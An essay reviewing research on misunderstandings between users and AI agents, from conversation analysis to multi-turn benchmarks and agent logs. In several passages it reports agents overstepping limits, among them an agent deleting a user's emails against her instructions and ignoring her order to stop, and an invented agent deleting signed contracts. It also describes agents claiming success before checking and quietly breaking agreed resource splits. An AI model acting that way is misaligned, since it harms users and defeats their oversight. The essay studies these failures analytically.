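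Tang and Xu's logs provide some support for this view, since developers rarely specified a whole task at the start and instead refined it as they saw results. In one example from the larger study, a developer asked for "pagination", wanting separate pages to click through, and the agent built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled. Both readings are reasonable, and the developer may not have thought about the difference until one of them was on the screen.

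But many complaints have another origin. Tang and colleagues put 15 per cent of their episodes down to an unclear or incomplete request, and 36 per cent to an agent that received a clear instruction and didn't follow it. Some developers, for instance, asked agents to stop requesting confirmation, or to keep using an existing to-do list, and had to ask again. Repeating an instruction doesn't help anyone work out what it means. (The language model that assigned the causes agreed with the human experts 72 per cent of the time, and for another 27 per cent of episodes it couldn't determine a cause.)

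The reply is therefore convincing about refinement but much less convincing about repetition. It also doesn't settle who does the repair, which can be a normal part of collaboration even when one side does most of it. In the control room, the assistant watched for the controller's oversights, and the controller made his decisions easy to follow. A user can hardly share the checking in this way with an agent that reports success before confirming it.

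### What the collections can't count

Twenty-one transcripts can show that a kind of repair exists, but not how common it is. A pattern that appears in seven of them might be rare among all the chats people have at work. Published accounts are also selective, because people choose which experiences are worth writing about.

Eight of Sato's 13 software accounts (62 per cent) included a setback, such as a corrected fault coming back or one fix breaking something else. That share may not reflect how often setbacks happen, because Sato can't rule out that they influenced which accounts were chosen. Only two of the first 11 accounts in the whole collection had such a setback, compared with six of the seven that Sato added later.

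The collection also over-represents people who keep good records. In the first search, 55 of the 90 candidates mentioned revising their prompts but left out the details, so Sato could not follow what had happened. The fullest record came from Zimin, a professional. Beginners who got stuck, gave up and wrote nothing are missing, so serious trouble may be more common than the accounts suggest.

Large logs solve the problem of sample size, but studies of them still report different rates. Tang and colleagues found about 5 misalignments for every 100 user turns in command-line sessions. Baumann and colleagues, studying the same kind of session, found about 46 objections for every 100 prompts. The two studies even share some sessions, because Tang and colleagues used an earlier release of the same dataset, SWE-chat.

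Much of this ninefold difference probably comes from what each team counted. Zimin's eight complaints about the list would count as eight objections but one episode. Tang and colleagues also discarded nearly half of the episodes they first extracted because the conversation did not support them well enough. Neither number measures how often misunderstandings happen, because an objection may concern a bug, a change of mind or an ignored instruction, and many misunderstandings never lead to an objection.

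A log can also make repair look less successful than it is. Tang and colleagues could not tell how 91 per cent of their episodes ended, but the trouble did not necessarily continue. People report a failure because they want it fixed, and once it is fixed they often move on to the next job without saying so.

Some repairs do not appear in the chat because the user makes them by hand, as Ana did when she rewrote the note in her email. *RECAP* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records both the chat and the changes to the code. Over several weeks, it captured 2,034 prompts and 8,239 code edits from 41 students on a software engineering course, about four edits for every prompt. Someone reading only the prompts would not know which suggestions the students had tried and discarded.

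## Misunderstandings in long agent tasks

A user can object to a chatbot's draft seconds after asking for it. In a long agent task, each action can depend on how the agent interpreted the instruction at the start. If that interpretation was wrong, most of the work may be wrong too, even if every step succeeded.

Most agent turns are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. But the longest turns have grown quickly. In January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, while the previous autumn the equivalent threshold was under 25 minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that each user message set off about ten actions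 on average and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

The more actions an agent takes, the more chances it has to go wrong. If each action had a 1 per cent chance of adding a wrong assumption that nobody corrects, the chance of at least one such assumption would be about 10 per cent after ten actions and 63 per cent after 100. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and agents do catch some of their own mistakes. This calculation understates the damage from misreading the request itself, because that mistake affects all the later actions.

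### Cleaning up the old files

In an invented example, Ana asks an agent to "clean up the old files" in a shared budget folder. She wants it to move last year's drafts into an archive, but the agent thinks she wants it to delete everything that nobody has changed for a year. The table uses Suchman's four columns.

| What Ana knows or does, unavailable to the agent | What the agent receives | What Ana sees | The reason for the agent's action |
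|---|---|---|---|
| By "old files" she means superseded drafts | "Clean up the old files in the budget folder" | "I'll start by finding the old files." | It takes "old" to mean unchanged for a year |
| She thinks 212 sounds about right for the drafts | A list of files with their dates | "I found 212 old files." | The list includes signed contracts, which nobody has had reason to change |
| She goes to a meeting | Confirmation of each deletion | "100 of 212 done." | It takes "clean up" to mean delete |
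| She glances at the folder, which looks tidy | A new list with no old files in it | "Finished. The old files are cleaned up." | It checks the result against its own definition of "old" |

The agent describes its work in Ana's words, so every report fits both readings and she has no reason to object until someone needs a contract. This is a garden path like the one at the photocopier, except that here the machine made the mistake and the user accepted it.

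None of the four replies Ana received contained useful next-turn evidence. If the second report had read "I found 212 files unchanged for a year, including 14 signed contracts, and will delete them", she could have made a third-position repair before the agent deleted anything.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Ana's request stayed the same throughout, but users often add details as they go, and then the model also has to combine several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and school maths, and split each into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The team ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

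In one maths problem, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay is fighting his sister, makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will probably answer three hours. The user then adds in the last message that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. That leaves Jay with 12 an hour, so the correct answer is five hours and the model has to discard its earlier calculation.

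Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split across several messages, with scores falling by an average of 39 per cent. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95 per cent of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower performance.

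The models could still do the tasks, and their best attempts were only 16 per cent worse than before, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues attribute this to four behaviours: the models answered too early and assumed the missing details, relied on their own earlier answers, gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation, and wrote long replies that added more assumptions.

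The best evidence that misunderstandings compound comes from a follow-up experiment in which the user gave information in pieces over a conversation, then restated all of it in one final message. The restatement raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent, but the model scored 90.9 per cent when it received the same information in a list with no conversation before it. It had all the information both times, so the earlier conversation lowered its score by about 14 points.

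### Users who never object

The simulated user in these experiments was unusually passive and responded to a wrong answer by just supplying the next fact. When people carry on like this, they usually imply that the last turn was acceptable. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models likewise treat a new detail as approval of what they have assumed so far. On this view, the models can still solve the task, but fail because users and models interpret the same words differently.

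Liu and colleagues repeated four of the six tasks with the pieces in a more natural order, and GPT-5.2's score fell from above 90 per cent to 48.5 per cent. They added a "mediator", a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the model doing the task. The mediator followed a short list of rules that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the full instructions. GPT-5.2 recovered to 72.6 per cent. On GPT-4o-mini, the mediator added 20 points, while a memory system that looked up relevant facts from earlier turns added only three. Forgetting therefore seems to explain little of the loss.

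The paper goes too far when it claims that bigger models and better training can't close the gap because the user has left out necessary information. By the end of these conversations, the user has supplied everything. Otherwise, the mediator could hardly have written a complete request. The mediator also had a rule to ignore the assistant's earlier replies, so some of its success may come from giving the model a fresh start without its own wrong answers, rather than from better understanding how a particular user talks.

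Passive users are somewhat realistic, since Ana behaved like one. But logs of real sessions show that developers often object when working with coding agents, so the experiments probably exaggerate how long an obvious mistake goes uncorrected. They are a better guide to mistakes that the user can't see.

### Retests on newer models

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the original tasks and tested eight models in September 2026. The average score fell from 91.7 per cent with a single message to 55.4 per cent with several messages. The table gives the results for two of the newest models.

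| Task | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several messages | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 95% | 65% | 95% | 77% |
| Code | 97% | 88% | 96% | 93% |
| Database queries | 94% | 42% | 94% | 43% |
| Calls to software tools | 95% | 51% | 87% | 41% |

The coding results are much better than the rest, perhaps because developers have trained these models heavily on conversations about code. If so, training can reduce the problem, contrary to what Liu and colleagues claim. The database results look suspicious because seven of the eight models, including one with only 8 billion parameters, scored between 36 and 43 per cent. When such different models do equally badly, part of the difficulty probably lies in the test.

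Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change and then reject it. In a problem about buying four bags, for example, the user suggests two, then decides to stay with four. The rejected proposal doesn't change the right answer, but the average score fell by another 8 points. In about 60 per cent of the new errors, the model's answer contained the rejected proposal. Chen and colleagues call this "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion. An agent with the same weakness could delete Ana's drafts because she once wondered aloud whether to delete them.

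Giving the model a list of the user's current requirements helps only partly. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Users Change Their Minds* that withdrawn requests continued to influence agents' answers and actions. Even agents given a correct statement of what the user finally wanted did worse than agents that had received the task in a single message.

Other tests found smaller losses, especially in software work. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), simulated users added details, revised them and switched between related tasks. GPT-5.5's score fell from 99 to 80.5 per cent in maths, but only from 86 to 80 per cent on real software problems, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 86 to 84 per cent. There were only 50 software problems, so these drops amount to three problems for GPT-5.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

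Three other models, including GPT-5.1, dropped to zero on the software problems, though not necessarily because they misunderstood every request. GPT-5.1 often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through the code. Tack and colleagues gave two models that were prone to this, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, a limit of 200, and they scored 76 and 72 per cent.

*ToolTurns* (2026) tested agents on a series of related requests that required tools, and reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 per cent on the opening request and 68.6 per cent on the second follow-up. Part of this modest drop may be an artefact of the grading, because the grading model couldn't see the evidence the agent had gathered for earlier requests.

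### Agents that break their agreements

When Ana's agent arranges something with Ben's, Ana and Ben might not see the conversation in which a misunderstanding arises. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied such conversations in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, using a game in which two agents share a limited supply of resources, such as wood and stone. Each agent has private projects that turn certain combinations of resources into points. Each can send up to five messages before both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing for that round.

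The researchers ran 720 four-round games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only problems that each model could solve alone with all the information, so any failure had to come from the interaction. When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs earned 63 per cent of the best possible joint reward if they could talk and 18 per cent if they couldn't.

Even so, the agents ordered too much in 15.7 per cent of rounds. A language model that reviewed the conversations found that agents had broken an agreed split in 41.7 per cent of these rounds. In some of those cases, an agent worked out a new order from scratch in its private notes, without mentioning the split it had proposed.

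The agents repaired obvious failures well. After a round that earned nothing, they almost never placed the same orders again, and 83 per cent of the next rounds earned something. But when a round earned something, though less than it could have, and the projects stayed the same, the pair repeated its orders 29 per cent of the time. Yao and colleagues identify two habits that help explain such results: agents stuck to early proposals, and they split resources equally when an unequal split would have earned more for both.

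Misunderstanding explains only some of these failures. In a further 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, Yao and colleagues showed both agents all the projects at the start. The share of rounds in which an agent was mistaken about its partner's situation fell from 37.5 to 1 per cent. But the rate of broken agreements fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent, and the pairs found the best solution no more often.

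Some agents may have broken an agreement because they spotted a more profitable order. That would be a difference in aims, which repair can't fix, and the study doesn't separate such cases from misunderstandings. It also included no pairs of people and none of the companies' most capable models, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better or whether the strongest agents still have the problem.

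### Dialogue as part of planning

Most agents plan privately and use language to take instructions and report results. İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Dialogue is the Plan*, argue that this division causes many coordination failures. In their example, one agent tells another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM and the other replies "Confirmed", but they assume different time zones. İnan and colleagues draw on Clark's account of joint action and propose making conversation part of how an agent forms its plan.

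Under one proposal, an agent would keep a record of shared commitments, separate from its private notes. A commitment would enter the record only after one party had presented it and the other had accepted it. Asking for clarification would be one of the agent's available actions, and the agent would weigh its value against that of going ahead. Evaluators would check both whether the agent completed the task and whether it raised any ambiguity before acting.

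This is a position paper with no experiments, which it lists as a limitation. Other studies offer some support. The agents in the negotiation game lost track of agreements that were still in their conversation, and a separate record might have helped them keep to those agreements. Models that confuse what a user mentioned with what the user decided might also benefit from a list of decisions. But Zhang and colleagues' agents still fell short when they had a correct statement of the user's wishes, so a record is unlikely to be enough.

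A record can also preserve a misunderstanding. In the meeting example, one agent presented "2 PM" and the other accepted it, so "2 PM" would qualify as a shared commitment. Ana and her agent could likewise record an agreement to "clean up the old files". The proposal helps only if the agent writes down its interpretation in more specific words, such as "delete all files unchanged for a year", and shows them to the user.

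İnan and colleagues also argue that ambiguity can be useful. People save effort by leaving things vague, because they can sort out any trouble as it arises. This depends on repair being easy. In a long task, people may notice the trouble only after an hour's work, so an agent has more reason than a conversational partner to settle the important details first.

### How often agents stop and users interrupt

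Some deployed agents already stop to ask users for clarification. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. In Baumann and colleagues' study of open-source developers, agents rarely stopped to ask. The two studies cover different users and may count questions differently, and Anthropic was studying its own product. We therefore don't know how often agents ask in ordinary use. In both studies, users interrupted agents in fewer than one in ten turns.

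Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent, and to ask for approval for an action in 11 per cent. When users interrupted, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Users interrupted to change the requirements in only 5 per cent of cases.

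These figures don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments, as Anthropic acknowledges. An agent asks for clarification when it detects a possible misunderstanding. The agent in Ana's folder detected none, so giving it a way to ask would not have helped her.

New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That can work well, provided mistakes would be visible in what they are watching.

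Users find it harder to watch an agent's work when the agent passes some of it on. In 48 per cent of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent gave at least one task to a **subagent**, another copy of a model that works on part of the job. Anthropic acknowledges that users can no longer follow such work as a single thread of actions. Each handover is also a new request that the subagent may misread.

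Most mistakes leave time for a correction. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That comes to about 8,000 actions in its sample of nearly a million, and these are where asking the user first is most likely to be worth the interruption.

### The inbox that kept shrinking

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, posted on X that an agent had deleted emails against her instructions. The agent, OpenClaw, is open-source and runs on the user's computer. She had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. These instructions had worked on a small test inbox.

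Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew too long for the model to process, so the software compacted it, replacing the older part with a summary. By her account, the instruction to wait was lost in the process. The agent started deleting emails. From her phone, she told it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

Her original instruction was clear, and the agent had followed the same arrangement before. If it had asked at the start whether to wait for her approval, she would have said yes, and the software would later have lost that answer too. The cause was therefore a memory fault, which better wording would not have prevented.

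The order to stop also left nothing to misunderstand. The reason it had no effect is less clear. The software may have held new messages until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and carried on. Either would be a fault in the system rather than a misunderstanding.

Conversation analysis helps explain why Yue got no warning. The test inbox had given her good next-turn evidence that the agent understood the rule, but that evidence was out of date once the software rewrote the conversation. An agent that has lost an instruction to wait looks the same as one that is obeying it, until it acts. If the agent had told her before the first deletion what it was about to delete and on whose approval, she would have had a chance to object.

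Turn-taking explains part of the rest. From her phone, Yue could send a message at any time, but she couldn't make the agent give up its turn, as a person can by interrupting a speaker.

An agent that has lost an instruction may also lose the reason to check with its user, so users can't rely on it to check. Keeping the rule outside the conversation, as İnan and colleagues suggest for shared commitments, would have prevented it from being lost in the summary. A setting that blocked deletion without Yue's approval would have been safer still, because it would have worked even if the agent forgot her instruction.

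## The dispute over using conversation analysis in machine design

Since the late 1980s, researchers have argued about whether designers could build the rules of conversation into a machine so that software enforces them, much as a setting can block an agent from deleting files.

### Early attempts

Thomas (1990), in *Conversation Analysis in Interactive Computer System Design*, quotes Schegloff's remark that even an answering machine follows social as well as mechanical principles. For example, it tells callers to wait for the beep. Thomas argues that designers should use such principles deliberately instead of relying on intuition.

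*Computers and Conversation*, a 1990 collection edited by Paul Luff, Nigel Gilbert and David Frohlich, described several systems based on conversation analysis. Hirst (1991) reviewed the collection at length in *Does Conversation Analysis Have a Role in Computational Linguistics?*

One of these, Frohlich and Luff's Advice System, answered questions about British welfare benefits. Users built sentences from menus. Every utterance, by user or system, was a question, an answer or a statement, so one utterance could follow another in 36 ways. The designers used findings about turn-taking to rule out ten or eleven of these. For example, they did not allow a statement straight after a question, even from the same speaker. Hirst objected that people often talk this way, as in "Can I get disability benefits? I broke my arm at work last week."

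The Advice System had no real users yet, but Pirkko Raudaskoski tested a telephone message service on callers, typing in what they said and reading the program's replies aloud. The program had five ways to start a repair, including "Sorry?" and a guess at what the caller meant.

One caller wanted to leave a message for Eve. The program checked this with her but couldn't process her answer, "A message for Eve, that's correct", so it asked what she wanted to do. She took this as her cue to give the message, that Judy was at home. The program asked "Do what?" and she repeated the message. When the program listed its options again, she assumed that it had taken the message and started on one for Fred. The program had processed none of this, and its attempts at repair had misled her. Raudaskoski concluded that machines should show exactly where the trouble is instead of copying people's repair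 questions.

### Moore's patterns

The most developed attempt to use conversation analysis in machine design is the Natural Conversation Framework, which the sociologist Robert Moore led at IBM. Moore and Arar (2019) describe a library of 100 patterns, or reusable outlines of short exchanges. In the TechTarget interview *Conversational UX design*, they present the work as translation, because conversation analysts write for other social scientists and not for people who build things.

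The pattern called Sequence Abort covers a user who drops a request:

1. The user asks for something and the program replies.
2. The user cancels, for example with "never mind" or "forget it".
3. The program acknowledges this and does not pursue the request.

To build the pattern into a dialogue, a designer decides which phrases count as cancelling and what the program says in the third step. In a version that Moore, An and Ren described in 2023, the program chose at random from replies such as "Suit yourself!" and "If you say so". A designer who finds these rude can replace them with "Okay" or leave the reply empty. The same pattern works in a program for a bank or a car dealer.

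The pattern shows where an acknowledgement belongs, but not which one is right for a particular customer. For example, "Suit yourself!" fits the sequence but could lose a sale.

### Button's objection

Button's chapter in the same collection, *Going up a blind alley* (1990), argued that such systems were not really using the rules of conversation. People **orient** to these rules, meaning that they treat them as applying to what they do. The rules don't cause people's behaviour, whereas a program's rules do cause its behaviour.

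*Computer Rules, Conversational Rules* (Chapman, 1992) gives the example of shaking hands with someone you have just met. You can keep your hands in your pockets, but the rule still applies, because the other person may think you rude. Chapman sums up Button's argument in four contrasts.

| Rules in a program | Rules in conversation |
|---|---|
| The program contains them | People usually have no explicit version of them |
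| They produce the behaviour | They do not produce the behaviour |
| The program cannot break them | They apply even when someone breaks them |
| They work like mathematical laws | They work like social norms |

People can also use a rule to change a situation. Hirst quotes an example from Heritage in which the rule is that people greet only those they know. If a man greets a new colleague, he is probably using the rule to treat the newcomer as an acquaintance rather than breaking it.

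Button added that the rules don't specify when they apply. For example, turn-taking rules depend on transition-relevance places, but participants have to work out where these are as each turn unfolds.

Hirst was unconvinced. He argued that a planning program can also choose a rule for its effect, and that a program that reasons from past cases might cope with situations that no rule covers. He added that designers need the machine's conversations only to be usefully similar to people's.

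Chapman thought that Hirst had missed the point, since a program that chooses between stored rules still contains them. But Chapman also rejected Button's view that computers could never converse. On an Ethernet network, only one computer may transmit at a time. If two start together, they detect the collision and send their messages again. Chapman argued that no computer on the network contains this rule, which describes what they do together, and that none could follow it alone, because it can't tell when another is about to start.

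The analogy does not extend to norms, because nobody holds a computer accountable for a collision. Chapman considered this the hard part of the problem. He suggested that a machine might come closer to being accountable by giving reasons for its actions, repairing misunderstandings and negotiating where the trouble lay.

### Language models and the rules

In *On the nature of rules and conversation*, Fordham and Gilbert (1995) replied that Button had misunderstood how varied computation can be. A grammar uses rules very differently from the "micro-rules" of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models.

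These models learn from examples of talk, so nobody has to give them the 1974 rules of turn-taking. Much of Button's criticism of the Advice System therefore doesn't apply to them. A model's calculations produce its replies, but they are no more rules of conversation than the activity of Ben's brain cells is. The model can also break a conversational rule, for instance by ignoring a question.

The point about norms still has force. If Ben says "Okay" and sends the wrong file, Ana can hold him responsible, and he will probably be more careful next time. A model can apologise without changing how it behaves afterwards. Its developers can train a later version to avoid the mistake, but that does not make the model accountable to Ana.

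Designers still write rules, but now often as instructions in plain language. In *NC-Bench*, Moore, An and colleagues (2026) instructed models to play a used-car salesman who asks for one detail at a time. A model may not follow such an instruction, so the researchers use Moore's patterns to test its responses. They remove the last turn from a short dialogue, have the model write a new one, and use another model to classify the type of action in that turn. The table shows results for everyday conversation.

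| What the model should do | Six small open models | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | 95–100% | 100% |
| Answer again after "No, I meant..." | 85–100% | 95% |
| Repeat its last answer on request | 5–75% | 25% |
| Acknowledge "got it" | 55–100% | 95% |
| Drop the subject after "never mind" | 45–100% | 95% |

The scores for third-position repair in the second row look encouraging, but they measure only the type of action. If a user said, "No, I meant the roads", another answer about shelters could still pass. Corrections also caused more trouble in service requests, where scores ranged from 35 to 95 per cent and models tended to keep asking for details they already had.

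The poor scores for repetition may be too harsh. Most of the failures were paraphrases, and Hirst cites research showing that when a listener says "What?", speakers tend to simplify what they said if it was complicated. They repeat it more or less unchanged only if it was already simple.

### Shared words, different meanings

Stuart Reeves, who worked on the Echo studies, doubts that conversation analysis and artificial intelligence can simply exchange findings. In *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Reeves warns that the fields' basic ideas may be **incommensurable**, meaning that they lack the common ground needed to compare them. Engineers borrow everyday words such as "learning" and "recognition" for technical processes. The technical and everyday senses then blend, and people can disagree without noticing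 that they mean different things.

Reeves describes several ways conversation analysts can respond. They can try to win over AI researchers, as Reeves thinks Moore and Arar do. They can also supply studies that help designers, acquire technical skills and study AI work from the inside, or criticise the concepts of AI, as Button did. If they supply studies, designers may decide which questions matter. Suchman's work shows another danger, because textbooks turned her criticism of one theory into a new theory.

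*The (Ir)relevance of Ethnomethodology and Conversation Analysis for Technology Companies* (Rudaz, 2025) describes how the problem appeared in the daily work of a company that made social robots, which Rudaz studied for several years. When staff used people's practical knowledge in "user experience" reports, much of it "leaked out". Disputes with engineers that seemed to be about method were often about whether anyone can put such knowledge into words well enough. Rudaz traces many of the difficulties to the mistaken belief that designers can extract rules from human conduct and embed them in an agent.

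This workplace evidence supports Button, but it comes from only one company and mainly concerns rule-based agents. A language model learns from the talk itself, so it may pick up some of what a report leaves out. But it can't learn what its training data also omits, such as a glance that wasn't recorded in the transcript.

### Garfinkel and the other violinist

Button's objection also raises the question of whether exchanges with machines are conversations at all. Reeves (2019), in *Conversation considered harmful?*, points out that it is unclear what "conversational" means for these systems. Porcheron and colleagues denied that the Echo takes part in conversation. Half a century earlier, Garfinkel had studied what the person contributes to such exchanges.

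*Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs Garfinkel's work on ELIZA from his archive. ELIZA was a program Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT between 1964 and 1966. It searched a typed message for keywords and replied from a script. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask about their family, and if it found no keyword, it might reply "Please go on". In its best-known script it played a psychotherapist. Some users thought it understood them, which Weizenbaum called "delusional thinking".

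Garfinkel had another explanation for exchanges with ELIZA. In his earlier experiments, people asked a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems and received random answers. They made sense of these answers, sometimes by asking another question to find out what the counsellor "had in mind". Their effort typically left them more satisfied with the exchange. At a meeting in 1968, Garfinkel said that ELIZA supplied only "one half" of an exchange, and that nobody could understand what it was doing until "the other violinist" joined in.

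In 1969 Garfinkel tested a similar program called LYRIC at the University of California, Los Angeles, and deliberately caused trouble. In one session he typed little except hesitations. When he wrote "Well" followed by a row of dots, LYRIC replied, "I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY. TELL ME MORE." The session ended with the message "MACHINE DOWN". Garfinkel saw this as a success because a breakdown revealed what the user had been supplying. The archive contains only fifteen LYRIC sessions, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it.

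Pütz and Esposito later made a similar argument about ChatGPT. This argument helps explain why people don't notice misunderstandings, since a user who is good at making sense of replies will also make sense of a wrong one.

But people do this interpretive work with each other too, so it can't by itself show that an exchange with a machine isn't a conversation. Fordham and Gilbert argued that Button had not ruled out computers that converse, and that any real obstacle lay in the nature of the interaction and of cognition. Unlike random answers, a language model's replies depend on what the user says, and coding agents solve more problems after a user answers their questions. The model therefore contributes more to the exchange than ELIZA did, whether or not one calls the result a conversation.

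### What the field has studied

Most of the evidence from conversation analysis predates these models. Mlynář and colleagues reviewed 53 publications from 1994 to 2022, and last searched for them three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Of these, 27 involved robots, 13 involved voice interfaces, and only two involved chatbots. Just 11 used recordings of interactions that would have happened without the researchers. In the others, researchers recruited people, placed a machine somewhere for people to use, or brought people into a laboratory.

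Besides miscommunication, the main themes were how people open and close interactions with machines and how they use gaze and other non-verbal signals. Some findings support borrowing from human conversation. A robot that restarted its sentence when a listener looked away was better at getting their attention. In another study, a robot that returned people's gaze as it greeted them got far more responses than one that only spoke.

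The review did not assess the quality of the studies. It reports that conversation analysis and ethnomethodology have influenced research but have not substantially changed how companies usually design technology.

### Rival explanations of breakdown

Chapman notes that conversation analysts describe patterns of interaction and do not look for causes. Many of them would therefore not go as far as claiming that breakdowns happen *because* user and machine cannot repair misunderstandings. That claim competes with at least three other explanations, which make different predictions.

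| Explanation | What should happen as models improve | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capability: the model is bad at working out what people mean | Breakdowns become rarer in every kind of task | A more capable model does better with the same information and training incentives |
| Training incentives: training rewards answers that look complete | Breakdowns continue until the rewards change | Two copies of a model behave differently after training with different rewards |
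| Missing information: the user left out something the model needed | Breakdowns continue whenever requests are incomplete | The same model succeeds when it has the full request |
| Lack of repair: nobody sees the misunderstanding in time | Obvious breakdowns become rarer, and hidden ones make up more of the rest | The same model does less harm if it shows its interpretation before acting |

Missing information matters, as the coding agents' questions showed. But it can't explain why models given all the facts over several messages did worse than models given them in one list. It also doesn't explain a result in *NC-Bench*, which gave models a passage that did not contain the answer to a question and instructed them to say something like "I don't know" in such cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85 per cent of the time, but the small open models did so only 20 to 65 per cent of the time and otherwise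 usually answered the question.

Moore and colleagues argue that training matters more than size. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 91 per cent on everyday conversation, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 85 per cent, but it came last on service requests, at 62 per cent. Most patterns had only 20 examples per set, and the test included none of the most capable models, so the results are weak evidence about what happens as models improve.

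A failure to repeat a sentence is more revealing. Missing information and limited capability are unlikely to explain it, because the sentence is already in the conversation and copying it takes little ability. Moore and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that discourages repetition, but they did not test this by changing the training.

Lack of repair and missing information are hard to separate, because repair is one way to supply what is missing. The difference is clearer when the user has given enough information but the model misreads it. For example, Ana might ask for the budget summary and the agent might select the full budget by mistake. Researchers could compare two versions of the same agent, one that sends the file immediately and one that first displays "I'm about to send all sixty pages" so that Ana can correct the mistake. İnan and colleagues' proposal to make dialogue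 part of planning would involve similar checks.

If the agent selected the wrong file equally often in both versions, but Priya received it less often in the second, repair would explain why fewer mistakes reached her but not why the agent misread the request. To explain the misreading, researchers would also have to vary the model's capability and training. They would need real users too, because a simulated user who reads every message would make the display look more effective than it would be for someone in a meeting.
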